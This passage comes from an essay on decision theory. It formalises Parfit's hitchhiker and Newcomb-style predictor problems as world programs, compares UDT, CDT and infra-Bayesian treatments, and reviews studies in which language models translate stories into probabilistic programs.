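In the tree with the imagined decision, he could also randomise. If he pays with probability p each time, his expected payoff is

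10,000 + 979,990p − 980p²

which is highest when p is 1, so randomising doesn't help him as it helps the absent-minded driver.

Both changes add something to the story. A traveller whose intention can't change no longer has a choice to make in town, and the story was about that choice. The imagined decision requires the driver to use something like simulation, and the line joining it to the real decision is ambiguous in the same way as the line in the absent-minded driver's tree.

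### A program that calls the policy

The traveller's policy can also be an input to a program that describes the world:

```
world(policy):
    plan = policy("in town")
    with probability 0.99, reading = plan
    otherwise, reading = the opposite of plan
    if reading is "don't pay", return 0
    if policy("in town") is "pay", return 999,000
    return 1,000,000
```

The program calls the policy twice, once for the driver's reading and once for what he does in town. Running it many times with each policy gives averages close to $989,010 and $10,000. The writer has to list every observation the traveller might respond to and every place where his response affects the outcome. If the driver judges people by their faces, the first line must be removed and her reading becomes a chance event that doesn't depend on his policy, so refusing is better. The phrase "reads intentions" can leave it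 unclear whether her reading depends on his policy, but someone has to decide this before the program can run.

The format favours UDT, because the obvious way to use such a program is to compare the average results of whole policies. To work out what he should do in town according to EDT or CDT, one has to discard the runs in which the driver leaves him behind. The program also doesn't distinguish between methods of prediction that produce the same dependence. It could describe a driver who is a good judge of character or one who simulates him and occasionally misreads the result. That difference matters to a follower of CDT who wonders whether he is the simulation.

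Dai's own version is harder to use. According to McAllister, someone has to specify a list of programs, the agent's possible inputs and outputs, the histories each program might produce, and the utility of those histories. The function M in Dai's formula, or "mathematical intuition", then assigns probabilities to the histories. McAllister points out that Dai doesn't specify precisely how this function works, or how much of the programs' source code it has access to.

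The writer of the hitchhiker program showed where the traveller's policy matters by calling it in the line that determines the driver's reading, so we don't need intuition to find the dependence. A program describing a whole universe might instead contain a copy of the traveller's code with all the names changed. His choice would still affect the driver's reading, but searching for calls to his policy would not reveal this, and no general method can find every such dependence.

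### A forecast the agent can calculate

A program can still leave a choice open, as in cousin_it's problem, now called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor examines the agent's source code for a limited time, and the much faster agent can work out the forecast by running the predictor's code. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* collects later discussions, including one about whether the problem is "fair".

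For Newcomb's problem, the program is:

```
world():
    if predictor() is "one box", B = 1,000,000
    otherwise, B = 0
    if agent() is "one box", return B
    return B + 1,000
```

This description is complete once the code for predictor() and agent() is filled in. It contains no chance events and returns the same amount every time, but it doesn't settle whether the predictor's output depends on the agent's choice.

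A two-boxer will say that it doesn't, because once the agent has run the predictor's code, it knows what is in Box B, and taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a version in which both programs reason by proving theorems, and the agent's formal system can't prove that the predictor's is consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including that the agent will take one box. So as far as the agent knows, a forecast of one-boxing could be wrong. The discussion grants that one could argue for two-boxing on this basis.

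A one-boxer will reply that the predictor made its forecast by examining this agent. A crude program that always takes one box is easy to predict, so it gets $1,000,000. The fast agent calculates that Box B is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. On this view, the box is empty because the agent responds to its calculation by taking both boxes, so being able to calculate the forecast costs it $999,000.

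The proofs give another reason for doubt. In the version with theorems, the agent can prove "if I take one box, I get $0" but not "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000". In ordinary logic, an if-statement is true whenever its first part is false, so both statements are true of an agent that takes two boxes. According to the discussion, it is worrying that the agent proves only one of them. If it proved both, it would at least be clear that the proofs don't show what one-boxing would achieve.

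The same code is consistent with the forecast being settled or unsettled when the agent compares its policies, so whoever turns the program into a prior has to decide which it is. If the agent compares them before doing the calculation, and expects the forecast to match whichever policy it picks, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. If it compares them after finding that Box B is empty, one-boxing is worth nothing and two-boxing is worth $1,000.

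A writer can avoid the dispute by requiring the world program to receive the agent's policy as an input and contain no other reference to the agent. A predictor can then find out what the agent would do in any situation, but it can't inspect how the agent decides. This excludes the "agent simulates predictor" problem and worlds that reward an agent for having short source code. But an agent inside the world it is reasoning about can't assume that its world has this form.

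### A set of distributions

When a story leaves a number open, the writer can give a range instead of choosing one. Suppose we know only that the driver's accuracy is between 90% and 99%, both for people who will pay and for people who won't. Paying is then worth at least $899,100 and refusing is worth at most $100,000, so the traveller doesn't need a more precise figure. If the accuracy could be as low as 50%, refusing is better by $500 at the bottom of the range, and he needs a rule for choosing when different distributions in the range favour different choices.

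The usual rule is to choose the policy with the best worst case, as Gill did in Monty Hall. In both problems, the chosen policy can depend on what the set includes. Suppose the driver might take one traveller in 200 regardless of the traveller's intentions.

| | She reads intentions correctly 99% of the time | She takes one in 200 regardless | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $989,010 | $4,995 | $4,995 |
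| Don't pay | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

If he judges by the worst case, he refuses to pay. Refusing gains him $5 if she picks people regardless and costs him $979,010 if she reads intentions. Someone with a single prior would pay if the probability that she reads intentions were above about one in 196,000. The set can't represent the judgment that one kind of driver is much more likely than the other. He would also pay if he used a different rule, minimising the most he could lose by choosing the wrong policy.

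Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Diffractor, also judges choices by their worst case over a set of distributions. It represents a predictor by including an environment for each possible forecast, with an imagined unlimited reward if the agent acts against the forecast. Environments with a wrong forecast are therefore never the worst case, and only those with a correct forecast affect the choice.

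In one of the hitchhiker's environments, the driver expects him to pay and takes him with probability 0.99. In the other, she expects him to refuse and takes him with probability 0.01. If his policy is to pay, the second environment gives him a 1% chance of reaching town, where paying proves her wrong and earns him the unlimited reward. The first environment is therefore the worst case, and paying is worth $989,010. By the same reasoning, refusing is worth $10,000.

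These are UDT's numbers, but they depend on the driver sometimes making mistakes. If she never does, she always leaves him in the desert when she expects him to refuse, and there he can't prove her wrong. His worst case is then $0 under either policy, so this simple version gives him no reason to pay.

A set can also represent uncertainty about which prior is right. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski's imaginary critic supposes that people have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates and can't tell which is correct, but a superintelligent AI will be able to. If the AI used UDT with equal weights on both, the result might be a catastrophe according to the correct prior. The critic therefore wants the AI to learn which prior is correct and use it. Demski replies that people are in the same position, because they are also still working out what their prior should be.

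The critic claimed that an agent has to trust its own prior because, by its own calculations, no other beliefs would serve it better. Demski answers that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's probabilities are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. In that case, she can't write down the prior she would most like to put into the problem.

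### Translating stories automatically

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) proposed having a language model translate English sentences into probabilistic programs, which a computer can use to calculate posteriors. They illustrated the idea with small examples, including tug-of-war matches and family trees, and called the paper "prospective".

*Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) compared such translations with human judgments, using stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and the biathlon. A typical story gives the results of several matches, followed by questions about a player's strength, her effort in one match, and who would win a new one. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, translated the results and questions into code, wrote background assumptions in English, listed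 which quantities depended on which, and then wrote the rest of the program.

Each of the three experiments left readers more to fill in than the one before. In the first, with 78 participants, the stories explained how strength and effort affect the result. In the second, with 80, the stories mentioned these factors but didn't explain how they combine. In the third, 20 people read stories with an extra remark from another participant, for example that a player had pulled a muscle. Participants gave five answers to each question to show how uncertain they were. The researchers generated ten programs for each story.

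The programs' average answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. When the same language model answered the questions without writing a program, its answers usually matched people's less well, especially in the third experiment. It tended to give surprising results too much weight, so a single loss could reverse its assessment of a player who usually won. In the biathlon stories, the two methods matched people's answers about equally well.

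The programs contain many numbers that the stories don't. In one story, Kay pulls a shoulder muscle in the first match of a tug-of-war. The program gives every player a 5% chance of this injury in each match and multiplies an injured player's strength by 0.7. The language model also tended to supply the same assumptions every time. When the canoe-racing stories left out the detailed background, people's answers changed noticeably, but the programs' answers hardly changed.

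Wong and colleagues also report that the programs often didn't account for an injury's effect on later matches until the researchers gave the language model code for reasoning about time. Some programs left out an average that the model's own English description had called for. The final check tested only whether a program ran and returned answers, so a program could pass without matching the story.

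The programs also condition on what a remark says without modelling why someone made it. The participants who wrote the remarks were told to make a particular result seem more or less likely. Treating their remarks as plain facts resembles naive conditioning in the Monty Hall problem.

Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a similar method to produce training data. Language models wrote 14,912 stories about sport, healthcare and other subjects and translated them into programs. The researchers then trained smaller language models to reproduce the programs' posteriors. They tested one, a version of Llama, on sports stories with patterns of results that it hadn't seen in training. The R² between its answers and people's, which would be 1 for a perfect linear relationship, rose from 0.509 before training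 to 0.775 afterwards. The programs from the 2025 study scored 0.769.

The trained models also came closer to the programs' posteriors than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, a much stronger model from Google. But this comparison treats each program's posterior as the truth, so a model that filled the gaps in a story with different but reasonable assumptions would count as wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how faithfully the programs represent the stories, and they checked only a selection.

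*RefineStat* (2025) fits statistical models, written as programs, to data sets rather than translating stories. It reports that language models often produce flawed programs when asked for them directly. When a program fails standard reliability checks, it replaces the prior or another part of the model. The constraints it calls "semantic" concern the rules of the programming language, such as whether a distribution is valid, not the meaning of an English description.

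None of these experiments included a decision problem like Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a predictor responds to the agent's policy. Most of their questions were about what is probable, not what someone should do. Agreement with human judgments would also be a poor test for such problems, since a translator that matched most people's answers to Monty Hall would be wrong. To translate the hitchhiker, a language model would have to infer from the words "reads intentions" whether the line of code for the driver should call the traveller's policy.
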